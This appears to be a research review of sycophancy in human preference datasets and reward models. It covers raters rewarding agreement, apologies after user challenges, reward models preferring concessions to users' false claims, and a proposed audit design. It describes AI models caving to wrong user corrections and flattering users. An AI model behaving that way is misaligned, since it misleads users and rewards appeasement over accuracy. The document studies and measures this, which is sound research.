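| Trait | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
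|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates feelings | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Is indirect | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepts the framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

In both samples, preferred responses were significantly more validating and more indirect, but no more likely to accept the user's framing. Accepting the framing is the trait closest to agreeing with a claim, since raters can reward comfort without rewarding a false answer. The results do not show whether the comfort was excessive, because the researchers did not separate out the requests that deserved it. They also pooled the three advice collections, so the preferences of human raters cannot be separated from those of AI raters.

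The differences are small compared with the gap Cheng and colleagues found between finished assistants and people. On a separate set of advice questions, 11 models validated the user in 72 percent of their replies on average, while people did so in 22 percent of theirs. Unless training greatly enlarged the five-point difference between preferred and rejected responses, much of this tendency must have come from somewhere else. A third of the rejected responses in the advice sample were also validating, so the models that wrote them already tended to validate users before these raters saw their work.

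### Finding features without naming them first

All these researchers decided in advance what to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method, WIMHF, that first finds how the responses in a dataset differ and then names the differences.

An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other gives a representation of how the two responses differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using about four for each pair. This restriction encourages each feature to stand for a single recognizable contrast.

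A language model names each feature by reading five pairs in which the feature is strong and writing a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the results correlate with the feature. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

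Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. These are some of the features that bear on agreement and directness:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
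| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and leaves out criticism | +12 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |

A preference for directness does not favor either side of a dispute, because "The capital is Canberra" and "You're right, the capital is Sydney" are equally direct. It would count against "I'm not certain. Where did you read that?", which may be the best reply when the assistant is unsure. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty. If it did, it might respond to a challenge by defending its answer too firmly or by abandoning it too completely.

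Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that preferred responses in HH-RLHF were *more* indirect. The two results may be compatible. Movva and colleagues held length constant, while Cheng and colleagues compared raw rates, and longer responses have more room for hedging. The studies also measured different features. An indirect response in *ELEPHANT* may offer several gentle suggestions, while the responses that lost in Movva and colleagues' analysis often expressed confusion or did not answer.

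When one response in Chatbot Arena refused a toxic request and the other complied, voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues later reversed some of these labels to make reward models safer. This is a different kind of deference from agreeing with the user, because complying with a request need not involve accepting a false claim. Among HH-RLHF raters, by contrast, a response that went along with a violent or illegal request was 14 points less likely to win.

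WIMHF could easily miss a preference for agreement. Its embeddings represent only the responses, and the same response, such as "The capital is Sydney", can agree with one user and contradict another. For HH-RLHF, accounting for how prompt and response combine made choices easier to predict from embeddings. The 32 features achieved only 30 percent of a trained reward model's improvement over chance on that dataset, compared with 93 percent on Chatbot Arena. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, where agreeing with a mistaken user would be easiest to recognize.

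### Why a rater might choose agreement

Raters may choose the agreeable response because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's belief and think the response is correct. The choice looks the same in the data, but each reason needs a different remedy. A kind correction might satisfy a rater who wants support, while a rater who shares the user's mistake needs better information.

An experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows that raters can prefer a response that agrees with a user's false claim, even when the raters did not make the claim themselves. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Crowdworkers, who were not allowed to look anything up, then chose between a response that explained the error and one that endorsed it. To make the endorsements as convincing as possible, the researchers had generated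 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that a preference model scored highest.

The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful response, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, which Claude 2 had rated as more likely to be true. The easiest included "sound can travel through a vacuum", and the hardest included "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". Someone who has always pictured a yellow sun, or who is persuaded by a well-written argument, may choose the wrong response in good faith. Asking more people with the same beliefs would not correct the error.

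Other evidence suggests that raters want support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader also judged how open each user seemed to disagreement. In Chatbot Arena, the margin for valid claims was +21.8 percent when users seemed closed to disagreement and +13.4 percent when they seemed open to it. For unverifiable claims, such as an account of a quarrel with a boss, the figures were +17.2 and +5.3 percent. When open users made invalid claims, the margin was −3.5 percent, so they more often chose the response that challenged them. Since Arena visitors vote on answers to their own questions, those who signaled they wanted agreement seem to have voted for it. Belief could still play a part, because people who invite criticism may be less sure of their claims.

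People who rate answers to their own prompts have both motives, since they are likely to believe what they wrote and they receive the support themselves. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that these raters favor agreement more strongly than people who rate answers to someone else's prompts do.

The datasets give this conjecture only mixed support. Movva and colleagues found that critical responses, which emphasize harms and negative consequences, did better on Reddit and worse in Community Alignment. The conjecture predicts this pattern, because most Reddit voters did not ask the question, whereas Community Alignment's annotators started their own conversations. But Reddit's answers come from people writing for an audience that also rewards jokes, so the site's culture could explain the difference equally well.

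Comparing Community Alignment with Chatbot Arena counts against the conjecture, or at least against the idea that writing the prompt is the main influence. People in both datasets judged answers to their own prompts, but when one response agreed with the user more than the other, Arena voters chose it 59 percent of the time and Community Alignment annotators only 52 percent. The figure for HH-RLHF is also 59 percent, although its crowdworkers were paid to act as users and may not have believed everything they asserted in the conversation.

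Differences in how the researchers collected the data could hide an effect of authorship. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters pick whichever answer they personally like, while Community Alignment annotators, who are taking part in a project about diverse values, may judge more deliberately. Arena also usually compares responses from two models, whereas Community Alignment had a single model write four responses reflecting different values. Movva and colleagues found that these four varied more in subject matter than in style or tone. For example, a choice between a budget holiday and a luxury one doesn't show whether the annotator minds being contradicted.

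A fair test would have a prompt's author and a stranger rate the same pair of responses. None of these analyses makes that comparison or separately examines messages in which the user disputes an earlier answer.

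## Is there direct evidence about apologies and concessions after a challenge?

There is very little direct evidence. No published study seems to have picked out the pairs in a preference dataset that follow a user's challenge and recorded which responses apologized and which conceded. The evidence about raters comes from broader features of responses, which only partly overlap with apologies and concessions.

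The best-known analysis of HH-RLHF, by Sharma and colleagues, has no feature for apologies or concessions. They asked Claude 2 to suggest features and merged the similar ones, which left the 24 listed in their appendix (the main text counts 23). The closest are politeness, empathy, friendliness and two kinds of agreement, with what the user says and with what the user implies. A reply that apologizes without conceding, such as "I'm sorry for the confusion, but the capital is Canberra", would probably score high on politeness and low on agreement. A concession would score high on agreement, but the weight on agreement could come almost entirely from conversations without a challenge.

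Newer methods leave the same gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list "stance instability under pressure" as a form of sycophancy, but their grader places every response on a single scale of agreement, which doesn't distinguish backing down from agreeing from the start. Movva and colleagues did not choose features in advance, but none of the features they highlight is an apology or a concession. Their method should detect apologies more easily than agreement, because the words of an apology are in the response itself. But it describes each dataset with only 32 features, and the rarest one they highlight occurs in 4 percent of examples. If replies to challenges are rarer than that, the method could miss even a strong preference among them.

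### Apologies for real mistakes

*Who's Sorry Now* comes closest to testing apologies directly. In the study, people chose between two apologies for the same mistake. The researchers recruited 195 people through the survey site Prolific. After they set aside the first 20 as a pilot and dropped 13 for failed attention checks or poor answers, they had 1,326 choices from 162 people. Participants read short conversations in which a chatbot makes a mistake while helping a user named Alice. It suggests nursing or teaching when she says she likes solving problems, cites a paper that doesn't exist, or gets the time of a booking wrong. After Alice objects, the chatbot apologizes and fixes the mistake.

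The rote version says only "I'm sorry" before the fix. The explanatory version adds a cause, such as a time difference the chatbot had overlooked, and the empathic version mentions the trouble the mistake may have caused. Explanatory apologies did best overall and rote ones worst, but the results varied with the mistake:

| Mistake | Most to least preferred | Statistically significant differences |
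|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Stereotyped career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic beat both others |
| Invented citation | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation. Some who rejected one saw it as an excuse, and a few who rejected the empathic version called it groveling. People who enjoyed casual conversation with chatbots tended to prefer empathic apologies, while those who didn't tended to prefer rote ones, so which apologies a dataset rewards may depend on who the raters are. The rote apology was also the shortest, so people may have chosen it less often partly because they preferred longer replies.

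Every option included an apology, so the experiment can't show whether people prefer an apology to none. It also can't show whether they prefer concessions, because the chatbot had made a mistake each time and every option corrected it. The only chatbot that refused to concede appeared in the attention check, and it was wrong.

If raters of training data have the same preferences, a reward model might learn to favor replies that explain what went wrong. Such explanations are useful after a real mistake, but when a user wrongly challenges a correct answer, the assistant would have to invent a cause for an error it didn't make, which is worse than just apologizing.

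In an older experiment, people compared apologetic replies with replies that mostly weren't apologetic. Chatbots of the time often ignored criticism or repeated the offense, and Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021), in *SaFeRDialogues*, tried to correct this through training. Crowdworkers wrote objections to offensive messages, and other crowdworkers wrote polite replies that accepted the objections. The researchers trained a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters on most of the resulting 7,881 dialogues, mixed with ordinary conversation. The share of its replies containing "sorry" rose from 15.5 to 98.4 percent on held-out dialogues of the same kind, but only from 4.7 to 6.1 percent in ordinary conversation.

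Crowdworkers then judged which of two replies would lead to a more civil conversation. They chose the newly trained chatbot's reply over the original's 83 percent of the time. That preference is large, but the question was about civility, the criticism was deserved, and the original chatbot was a weak baseline. When one user objected to an insult, it called the user a loser. People who prefer an apology to another insult may still prefer a polite correction to an apology when the assistant was right.

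Counting "sorry" also overstates the change in some ways and understates it in others. As Ung and colleagues point out, "I am sorry this is so difficult" expresses sympathy without admitting fault, and many of the original chatbot's uses of the word were of this kind. Crowdworkers classified about 90 percent of the trained chatbot's replies as apologies. Five stock replies, all of them apologies, made up 85 percent of its replies in these contexts.

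The chatbot sometimes apologized when it had done nothing wrong. In one conversation it mentioned that women could not vote until 1920. The user exclaimed that this was sexist, meaning the history, and the chatbot apologized as if it had said something offensive. Another version did much worse, saying "sorry" in 25 percent of its replies in general conversation, and only 40 percent of those replies fitted the context. Its ordinary training conversations came with short descriptions of the speakers, while the dialogues with apologies did not, so a missing description could serve as a cue to apologize. The chatbots learned from example replies, without preference pairs, so the experiment doesn't measure what raters reward, but it does show how easily training can attach an apology to a surface cue instead of an actual fault.

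### What users write after an apology

Users' messages after an apology offer another kind of indirect evidence. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) analyzed 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, collected from Chatbot Arena and a related demonstration site between April and August 2023. They searched the assistants' replies for apologies and the users' messages for hostility, which included insults, threats and attempts to override a model's rules. Users sent hostile messages after 3.16 percent of replies with an apology and 1.66 percent of other replies.

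The word list used to detect hostility is noisy, since a judge model classified only about 40 percent of the messages it flagged as hostile. But the pattern held with separate labels from OpenAI's moderation system. After adjusting for refusals, hedging, reply length and position in the conversation, the odds of a hostile message were 1.56 times as high after an apology using the word list, and 2.19 times as high using the moderation labels.

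Comparing whole models gives the opposite result. Across 24 models, those that apologized more received less hostility after their replies, with a correlation of −0.47. An invented example with two models shows how both findings can be true:

| Invented model | Replies with an apology | Hostility after an apology | Hostility after other replies | Hostility overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 2% | 1% | 1.2% |
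| Model B | 5% | 6% | 3% | 3.15% |

For each model, hostility is twice as common after an apology. Yet model A, which apologizes four times as often, receives less than half as much hostility overall. Its users are calmer whether or not it apologizes, perhaps because it makes fewer mistakes. Assuming that a pattern across groups also holds within each group is called the ecological fallacy.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that frequent apologies are a sign of a well-trained model, which attracts calmer users and frustrates them less. Their data fit the second part better than the first. A model's apology rate had almost no correlation (0.05) with hostility in users' opening messages. If apologetic models attracted calmer users, those messages should be less hostile.

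Neither pattern shows what an apology causes. A failed request can lead the assistant to apologize and the user to lose patience, even if the apology makes no difference. Hostility also tends to persist. When the researchers controlled for whether the user had already been hostile, the odds ratios fell from 1.56 to 1.25 and from 2.19 to 1.64. The remaining association could still come from difficult conversations, or from apologies that solve nothing. The researchers had a language model check 60 replies their search had flagged as apologies. It judged 53 to be genuine apologies, and 30 of those merely deflected the user.

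Zeng and colleagues propose that assistants trained on preference comparisons may learn to appease users with a short apology instead of fixing the problem. Their data can't test this, because a hostile message doesn't show which of two replies the user would choose, and their label for apologies doesn't record whether the assistant kept its claim. Taken at face value, more hostility after apologies would count slightly against the idea that users reward them, but a user can be annoyed by an apology and still prefer it to the alternative.

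### An audit that would answer the question

Anyone with access to HH-RLHF or Arena votes could look for the missing evidence. The audit would go as follows:

1. Select pairs in which the user's last message disputes something the assistant said. Note whether the user merely objects, proposes another answer or gives evidence.
2. For each response, record whether it apologizes and, separately, whether it drops the disputed claim. The people or models doing this should not know which response the rater chose.
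3. Check the disputed claim against a reliable source to establish who was right. Put disputes about values or private experience in a separate group.
4. Account for differences in length and in the quality of the answers.
5. Calculate the win-loss margin for concessions, once for disputes where the user was right and once for those where the assistant was right. Do the same for apologies.

HH-RLHF suits the first step better than Arena does, because both responses in a pair continue the same conversation. In Arena, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), visitors may continue the conversation before they vote. A vote after a challenge may therefore reflect the first answers as well as the replies to the challenge. The two models may also have given different first answers, so "That's wrong" could be true of only one of them. An audit of Arena would work best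 if it kept only conversations where both models made the same claim and the visitor voted right after the challenge.

Searching for "sorry" isn't enough for the second step, for the reason Ung and colleagues give. For concessions, coders should use only two labels, "kept" and "dropped". They should leave out unclear cases but count them separately.

For the fourth step, a logistic regression like those of Sharma and colleagues and Movva and colleagues would work:

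P(A chosen over B) = σ(β₁ × concession + β₂ × apology + β₃ × length + β₄ × quality)

Each term is the difference between response A and response B. Fitting the formula separately to disputes where the user was right and disputes where the assistant was right gives two values of β₁, the weight on conceding. If raters reward accuracy, β₁ would be positive when the user was right and negative when the assistant was right.

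The quality score must exclude the accuracy of the disputed claim. Otherwise, "The capital is Sydney" would get a low score for being false, and the regression would count part of the effect the audit is meant to measure as an effect of quality. A better score would cover only things like clarity, relevant detail and whether the reply gives reasons.

The clearest way to test what raters think of an apology itself is to compare two responses that both keep the claim or both drop it, where only one apologizes. An example is "I'm sorry for the confusion, but the capital is Canberra" against "The capital is Canberra." No published analysis reports how often such pairs occur.

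### Why the pooled figure can mislead

A hypothetical dataset shows why the third step matters most. Suppose an audit finds 1,000 pairs in which one response concedes and the other holds its position. The user is right in 800 of them, and raters choose the concession in 85 percent of those. In the other 200, the user is wrong, and raters choose the concession 40 percent of the time.

| Who was right | Pairs | Concession chosen | Holding chosen | Margin for concession |
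|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 800 | 680 (85%) | 120 (15%) | +70% |
| Assistant | 200 | 80 (40%) | 120 (60%) | −20% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 760 (76%) | 240 (24%) | +52% |

When the assistant was right, these raters preferred the response that held its position, so the bottom row alone doesn't show that raters reward backing down in general.

Their cave rate (40 percent) and correction rate (85 percent) add up to 125 percent, so they still lean toward giving way, but much less than the 76 percent figure suggests.

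A reward model trained on these pairs may learn something cruder than what the raters did. Suppose it can recognize a concession but can't tell who is right. It then has to use the same score gap *g* between conceding and holding in every conversation. Training minimizes

−760 × log σ(*g*) − 240 × log(1 − σ(*g*)),

which is lowest when σ(*g*) = 0.76, or *g* ≈ 1.15. The reward model therefore scores the concession higher in all 1,000 pairs, including the 200 where most raters' choices went the other way.

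A reward model that could tell whether the user was right would learn two gaps, about +1.73 when the user is right and −0.41 when the user is wrong, so it would favor holding whenever the assistant's first answer was correct. Real reward models can probably tell only some of the time. One might have learned the capital of Australia and score that dispute correctly, but apply the general pattern to a dispute about an obscure date or a long calculation.

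The usual check on a reward model, how often it agrees with raters, would barely reveal the problem. The crude model agrees with the raters on 760 of the 1,000 pairs, and the better one agrees on 800 (680 where the user was right and 120 where the assistant was). A developer would see 76 percent agreement instead of 80 and could easily mistake the gap for noise in the labels, even though the crude model's cave rate is 100 percent and the better one's is zero.

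Whether a reward model learns to favor conceding in general also depends on how often users are right. If the same raters judged 200 pairs where the user was right and 800 where the user was wrong, they would choose the concession 170 times in the first group and 320 times in the second. That is 49 percent overall, so the reward model would learn almost no general preference for conceding, even though the raters' standards were the same.

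Apologies can seem to be preferred for a similar reason. Suppose 90 percent of the conceding responses in the invented dataset apologize, only 10 percent of the holding ones do, and raters ignore apologies. In pairs where only one response apologizes, that response would still win about 75 percent of the time, because it is nearly always the one that concedes. In a search for "I apologize", apologies would then seem strongly preferred, even though no rater prefers them. The link between apologizing and conceding was far weaker in the replies that Alnasser and colleagues coded, but it may be stronger in HH-RLHF, where older models wrote the responses.

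An audit would also need enough pairs in which the assistant was right. If raters chose the concession in 40 percent of 200 such pairs, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 7 points, small enough to show that they preferred the assistant to keep its answer. With 50 pairs, the margin would be about 14 points, and raters with no preference could have produced the same 40 percent.

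## How can a reward model be tested for favoring concessions, and what do the tests show?

A reward model is easier to audit than a group of raters because it can score any text. Researchers can write their own pairs of replies, in which one concedes and the other holds its position, instead of searching a dataset for them. They can then score the replies and run the same test on other reward models. But the results depend heavily on how they write the replies.

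### A complete test

A complete test varies whether the assistant's first answer was right, whether its next reply keeps that answer, and whether that reply apologizes. For the question about Australia, a researcher would write two conversations. In one, the assistant says "Canberra" and the user says "That's wrong, it's Sydney." In the other, the two cities are swapped. The researcher would then follow each conversation with the same four replies: "The capital is Canberra", "The capital is Sydney", and each of these with "I'm sorry for the confusion" in front.

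Because both conversations use the same four texts, "The capital is Sydney" is a concession in one and keeps to the original answer in the other. A reward model that favored one of the sentences for its wording would therefore not appear to favor conceding in general.

Repeating this over many questions gives the reward model's cave rate and correction rate, with the higher-scoring reply counted as its choice. It also gives an apology effect, the average amount an apology adds to the score of an otherwise identical reply.

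For the cave rate and correction rate, both replies should apologize or neither should. The researcher should calculate the apology effect separately for holding and conceding replies, since an apology might raise the score of one and lower the score of the other. Only scores from the same conversation are comparable, because the Bradley-Terry formula determines the differences between scores but not their overall level.

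These invented scores show how three reward models might do on the Australian question:

| Reward model | First answer | Holds | Holds, apologizes | Concedes | Concedes, apologizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors holding | Right | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Favors holding | Wrong | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Favors conceding | Right | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Favors conceding | Wrong | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
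| Favors apologies | Right | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Favors apologies | Wrong | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The reward model that favors holding to the first answer passes when that answer was right, but when it was wrong, the model scores "The capital is Sydney" above the correction. The model that favors conceding passes when the first answer was wrong and fails when it was right. A test needs both right and wrong first answers, because either kind alone would miss one of these biases.

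The model that favors apologies ranks the replies correctly in both conversations when their tone matches. But if a researcher compared a plain "The capital is Canberra" (0.9) with an apologetic "The capital is Sydney" (1.1), the concession would win by 0.2, and the test would record a preference for conceding that was due entirely to the apology.

The two conversations also make it possible to separate a lean toward conceding from knowledge of the answer. Let *g* be the points a reward model adds for conceding and *t* the points it adds for a true claim, and assume the two simply add up. The conceding reply's lead over the holding reply is then

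*g* − *t* when the first answer was right, and *g* + *t* when it was wrong.

Half the sum of the two leads, *g*, measures how much a reward model favors conceding, and half their difference, *t*, measures how much it favors the correct answer. For the model that favors conceding, the leads are 0.4 and 1.4, so *g* is 0.9 and *t* is 0.5. For the model that favors apologies, the leads are −0.2 and 0.6, so *g* is 0.2 and *t* is 0.4. This second model also favors conceding slightly, but it favors the correct answer more. A reward model handles both conversations correctly only if *t* is larger than the absolute value of *g*. A high cave rate can therefore come from a strong preference for concessions, or from a slight one combined with a very weak preference for correct answers.

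The published audits discussed here each carry out part of this test, and none of them varies the apology by itself.

### Reward models after "Are you sure?"

Shapira and colleagues come closest to testing this, because in 2,888 of their conversations the user challenges the assistant by asking whether it is sure. In the rest, the user only adds a guess to a question, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise.

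For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. After a challenge, the supportive instruction was to switch to a different answer and justify the switch, so these replies were meant to be concessions. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 replies. A prompt's reward tilt is the average score of its supportive replies minus the average score of its accuracy-first ones.

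The tilt was positive on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and slightly more often after "Are you sure?" than after a guess. The share was similar for all three reward models, including the larger ones. Shapira and colleagues also found that the sign of the tilt predicted whether best-of-N sampling would make replies more or less sycophantic.

The result also means that on 60 to 70 percent of prompts, the accurate replies scored higher on average. The reward models still favored the user's mistake on a large minority of prompts, though less often than random scoring would, which would favor it on about half.

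The share of prompts with a positive tilt only approximates a cave rate, because the tilt depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on which reply wins. Suppose every accurate reply to a prompt scores 0, while 90 percent of supportive replies score 1 and the other 10 percent score −12. The supportive reply wins 90 percent of comparisons, but the tilt is −0.3.

Some of the positive tilt may come from style. In the muscle example, the supportive reply begins with "Yes, you're basically right", while the accurate one begins with "Actually, the correct answer is No." Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment and that the reward models may have scored the encouraging tone higher. The prompts also have flaws. In one listed wording, the user guesses the correct answer, so agreeing is right, and one of the example questions asks for the assistant's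 favorite color.

The study also has no correction rate, because Shapira and colleagues designed it around users who are wrong.

### Reward models and a user's stated opinion

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates on newer and stronger reward models. In its tests, the user states an opinion ("I think the answer is...") before the assistant has said anything, so the tests don't cover a user challenging an answer the assistant has already given.

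The multiple-choice questions came from four collections: grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), exam subjects (MMLU), general-knowledge questions with plausible wrong answers (PlausibleQA) and a mixture of reasoning tasks (BIG-bench). The reward model's own answer was the option it scored highest when the user gave no opinion. The user's suggestion was then added. The cave rate is how often a wrong suggestion scored highest when the reward model's own answer had been right. The correction rate, called the "help rate" in the paper, is how often a right suggestion scored highest when the reward model's own answer had been wrong.

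In each cell, the cave rate comes before the slash and the correction rate after it, both in percent:

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BIG-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 87 / 61 | 55 / 28 | 58 / 44 | 69 / 41 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 60 / 69 | 35 / 36 | 34 / 19 | 55 / 66 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 25 / 35 | 22 / 45 | 20 / 37 | 37 / 57 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 76 / 96 | 50 / 83 | 27 / 70 | 55 / 78 |
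| Skywork Llama 8B | 51 / 50 | 24 / 43 | 12 / 27 | 31 / 36 |

Cave rates ran from 12 to 87 percent and correction rates from 19 to 96 percent. In 9 of the 20 cells, the two rates add up to more than 100 percent, which indicates a lean toward the user's answer. Skywork Qwen 8B never leaned that way, while AllenAI's model did on every collection except PlausibleQA, so one reward model's results are a poor guide to another's.

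A low cave rate can also come from ignoring the user. On PlausibleQA, Skywork Llama 8B caved on only 12 percent of the questions it had right, but accepted only 27 percent of the corrections it needed. AllenAI's model caved about twice as often but accepted 70 percent of the corrections it needed, so it was better at distinguishing valid corrections from mistaken ones.

Four of the five reward models favored concessions most strongly in mathematics. This may be because the replies stated an answer without showing any working. A reward model that can't easily check the arithmetic has little to judge by except the user's opinion. Real assistants usually show their steps, which might make a wrong concession easier to spot.

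Reward models that were better in general were not always better at resisting users' mistakes. AllenAI's reward model scored 80 percent on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models, and the smallest Skywork model scored 70 percent. Yet across the four collections, AllenAI's model favored conceding to the user's mistake on 58 percent of the questions it had right, compared with 43 percent for the Skywork model.

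Some apparent caving may just be instability. Fein and colleagues also had the user suggest the right answer to questions where the reward model already ranked that answer first. AllenAI's model still ranked it first 99.6 percent of the time, so its ranking was stable unless the user disagreed with it. The DeBERTa model did so only 60 percent of the time, close to the 63 percent rate at which it favored wrong suggestions. It seems to have favored users' suggestions moderately often whether they were right or wrong, and to have stopped favoring some answers it had previously ranked first. DeBERTa is also much weaker in general, scoring 26 percent on RewardBench 2.

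The competing replies in this audit were almost identical ("The answer is..." followed by one option or another), so the supportive reply could not win by being warmer or longer. But the audit's cave rates can't be assumed to hold after a challenge. Huang and Zhang found that assistants' rankings on stated opinions were almost unrelated to their rankings on mild disputes, and the same could be true of reward models.

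Fein and colleagues compared the same answers with and without an opening expression of doubt, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think...". Adding the phrase to correct answers reduced how often they scored higher than incorrect ones by between 9 and 31 percentage points, depending on the reward model. Replacing the phrase with "I'm sorry for the confusion" would measure the effect of an apology. The apology could lower or raise an answer's score, because it may sound uncertain, which these reward models penalize, or polite, which they may reward.

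### Persuasive replies to misconceptions

In the older experiment by Sharma and colleagues, which used 266 misconceptions, the user also stated a belief but did not challenge an earlier answer from the assistant. This experiment is the best-known evidence about a reward model behind a commercial assistant. It tested the Claude 2 preference model, which Anthropic trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness.

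The preference model scored two replies, one that endorsed a misconception and one that corrected it. When the correction gave no explanation, the endorsement scored higher 95 percent of the time. When the correction explained the error, the correction usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

Five crowdworkers judged each pair, and their choices followed the same pattern. They saw only the explained corrections, so there is no human figure to compare with the 95 percent.

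That figure reflects how the replies were written as much as it reflects sycophancy. The bare corrections were short and written by people, while a preference model had picked each endorsement from thousands of attempts. A rater who cared only about detail and polish would have made the same choice. The gap between the two results suggests that an assistant whose answer is right should give its reasons when a user objects, because a bare "The capital is Canberra" may score lower than a well-written concession.

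The 45 percent is harder to attribute to style, but it may partly reflect gaps in the preference model's knowledge. The hardest misconceptions were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, and a preference model from the same developer may have had similar gaps. In the earlier formula, a small *t* would produce this result even with a small *g*. Fein and colleagues avoided the problem by first checking what each reward model favored when the user gave no opinion.

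Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the preference model could pick out a truthful reply among many sycophantic ones. They instructed a language model to agree with the user, generated 4,096 replies to each misconception and kept the one the preference model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75 percent of the chosen replies were sycophantic. An ideal judge that always picked a truthful reply when there was one would have chosen sycophantic replies about 25 percent of the time. So for around half of these misconceptions, the preference model scored a sycophantic reply above every truthful one. This is a hard test, because a model instructed to agree with the user may produce truthful replies that are rare and poorly written.

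### Edited replies, compared with human choices

One way to reduce differences in quality between replies is to start from one reply and edit only the trait being tested. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five traits, including sycophancy. They generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to flatter the user and agree more, then rewrote that version back into a neutral one, so that both replies in the final pair carried the same traces of rewriting.

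Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the flattering version about half the time. Four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data, chose it at a similar or slightly lower rate. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

On average, the reward models preferred the flattering version about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 41 percent of the pairs. If people and a reward model each picked the flattering version in half the pairs, independently of each other, they would disagree on 50 percent. The reward models were therefore only a little better than chance at predicting when people would prefer the flattering version. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the human judgments, since each majority was based on only three votes on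 a matter of taste.

The result for AI judges may matter more for training, because AI models label many popular preference datasets. If the judges in this study are typical, those labels could reward flattery more than human labels would. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used edited pairs to retrain reward models.

The edits added praise and agreement, in the style of "You're absolutely right to ask". They did not make an assistant withdraw a claim, because there was no earlier answer to withdraw. Opinion questions also have no answer key, so the experiment can't distinguish a deserved concession from an undeserved one. Bharadwaj and colleagues say they did not test longer conversations, which they note could be especially revealing for sycophancy.

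### Finding what a reward model has learned

These audits test a suspicion that researchers already had. Another approach is to label many traits at once and see which ones explain a reward model's scores. In *SEAL* (2025), Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the responses in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two were intended goals of the training (helpfulness and harmlessness), and the other 17 were traits a reward model might pick up by accident, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted

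score = α + β₁ × feature₁ + … + β₁₉ × feature₁₉,

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and α is a separate constant for each prompt. A coefficient β is the number of points the feature adds when the others stay the same.

One test compared two versions of a DeBERTa reward model from OpenAssistant, one trained without HH-RLHF and one trained with it. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 without HH-RLHF to 2.09 with it, and the one for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. This comparison comes close to showing how training on a particular dataset changes a reward model. The same comparison could be run on replies that follow a challenge, labeled for conceding and apologizing, and could show whether training on HH-RLHF raises the score of either.

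Even after training on HH-RLHF, the reward model's ranking differed from the human choice in 26 percent of pairs. In 8 percent of pairs, its ranking matched the human choice before the training but not afterward. GPT-4 Turbo's labels also differed from many of the human choices that the reward model did not match, so some of those human labels may be doubtful. A reward model may therefore favor conceding more or less than the raters do. When Revel and colleagues rewrote responses to sound more positive, the reward model's rankings became more likely to differ from human preferences.

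In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) asked which preferences reward models learn as general rules and which they learn only for particular pairs of responses. For each of two datasets, PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment, they trained 25 reward models on overlapping subsets, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 models but not the other 5. If the models trained on a pair gave the human choice a much higher average probability than the other models did, they had memorized that pair.

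The researchers then labeled every response for 84 features, including politeness, emotions and types of sycophancy, and measured how each one affected the models' success. The coefficients describe how well a reward model predicts the human choice, not how many points it gives a feature. A reward model that always scores an apologetic reply higher succeeds whenever the person chose the apology and fails whenever the person rejected it. A bias toward apologies therefore shows up as a gap between the model's success when only the chosen reply apologizes and its success when only the rejected reply does. A high value for the first case alone could have other explanations.

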